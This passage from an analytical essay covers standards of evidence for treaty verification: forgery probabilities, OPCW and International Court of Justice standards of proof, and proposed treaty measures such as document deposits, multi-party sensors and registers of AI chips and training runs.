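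But leaving f out is also a guess, because it sets the risk of forgery at zero. American courts made this mistake with DNA evidence. Many refused to admit a match without a sound estimate of the chance of coincidence, but none had ever rejected one for lack of a sound estimate of the chance of laboratory error. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma convicted Timothy Durham of rape, partly on a DNA match, although 11 witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had misread a mixed sample. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

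The formula is more useful for working out how large f can be before belief falls to a chosen level. With a 5% prior, p = 0.8 and e = 0.001, belief stays above 50% only while f is below about 4%. An official who can't estimate f can still judge whether there was more than a 4% chance that somebody would forge a uranium contract and get it past analysts who had read only a retyped text. Two officials who answer differently will at least know that they disagree about that chance.

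The objection does rule out publishing a figure such as 67% as a finding. Inspectors should instead give a range, the reasons for it, and the result at each end.

### The standards that inspectorates and courts state

The OPCW team that identifies users of chemical weapons uses "reasonable grounds" to believe as its standard of proof. Its fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns a chlorine cylinder that injured 35 named people at Kafr Zeita in Syria on 1 October 2016. The team set out four scenarios, two of which involved staging. In one, someone had released a real chemical and planted an old cylinder beside it. In the other, there was no chemical and the casualties were acting. Setting out these scenarios is an attempt to estimate f without giving it a number.

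The team then looked for evidence that would distinguish between the scenarios. Experts simulated more than 40,000 paths the cylinder could have taken, and chemists examined corrosion inside it, its paint and its brass valve. Unlike the investigators at Khan Shaykhun, the team checked the metadata of photographs and videos. The chain of custody was weaker because the OPCW received the cylinder only in April 2017, six months after the attack. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it.

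That standard is modest, and the team applies it to each claim separately. In its first report, on three attacks in March 2017, the team could not establish the specific chain of command behind the orders (OPCW, 2020). After the team reports, only the member states can find a breach. The IAEA's Board and the Security Council state no standard of proof for their votes.

The International Court of Justice requires much stronger evidence when the charge is grave. In Bosnia's genocide case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence (International Court of Justice, 2007). It gave no weight to a criminal tribunal's preliminary rulings that there were "reasonable grounds" or a case to answer, but accepted the tribunal's findings after a full trial as "highly persuasive". A charge can pass a preliminary ruling and still fail at trial. For example, judges let a genocide charge against Momčilo Krajišnik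 go ahead in August 2005, then acquitted him of it in September 2006.

An OPCW team's finding alone would therefore probably not prove a grave charge before the Court. It could still carry weight, as a UN report on the Srebrenica massacre did because it was prepared carefully and independently and drew on a range of sources.

Circumstantial evidence can meet even the International Court of Justice's standard for proving genocide. In May 2026 Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that the Court's approach was designed to make findings of genocide rare. On 19 November the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against a state, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The judges inferred intent from the whole pattern of events, as "the only reasonable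 inference". Myanmar's lawyers had argued that a UN fact-finding mission's conclusions fell short of the proof required, as The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide* reported.

None of these bodies converts its standard into a percentage. But suppose a body began from a 5% prior and required 95% before it imposed sanctions. It would need a ratio of 361, which one supplier can provide only if f is below about 0.3%. Two items with a ratio of 38 each would raise the probability to 99%, provided that no single forger could have made both. In practice, a high standard therefore requires a second, independent source.

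### What a treaty could require in advance

The Court said in 2007 that it is cautious with material "specially prepared" for a case and with material from a single source, and that it prefers evidence from the time of the events. A treaty can ensure that such evidence exists by requiring the parties to create it before anyone makes an accusation.

- **Comparison papers.** Each party deposits sample letters, stamps and lists of office-holders with the inspectorate every year. The IAEA had to ask Niger for these after the charge. The inspectorate must guard them well, because they would also help a forger.
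- **Sensors with several signing units.** One comes from each side and one from a third country, and the sensors also sign the inspectorate's daily number.
- **Registers.** For AI, these would cover chips, the power supply of large sites, and hashes of training records, filed when a run starts and ends.
- **Imagery contracts.** At least two operators in different countries photograph the relevant sites on a schedule and keep the archive open to inspectors in wartime. Commercial companies might want to be paid for that promise, or refuse it.
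- **A deadline for access.** Inspectors name the place, and the state has a fixed number of days to admit them. The Court's statute says that "formal note" shall be taken when a party refuses to produce documents, but Bosnia's request for unedited papers shows how little that can achieve. The Court didn't order Serbia to hand them over. A treaty should state what a refusal costs, and make an exception for secrets such as model weights when no trusted cluster is available.
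- **A standard for each step.** A single unverified report might justify questions, and two independent items a visit. A finding of violation should need evidence that the accuser never controlled, and evidence that the accused state has had a chance to answer.

States could also agree to let any party to a treaty take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, as the Genocide Convention does. Gambia brought a case against Myanmar under that convention even though it had no direct connection to the crimes there.

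The treaty should also require an accuser to tell the inspectorate which of its reports share a source. Intelligence services would resist, because even a confidential answer might help to identify a source. They might at least accept a duty to say whether each pair of reports shares a source, and to correct the answer and withdraw the affected reports if a source proves unreliable.
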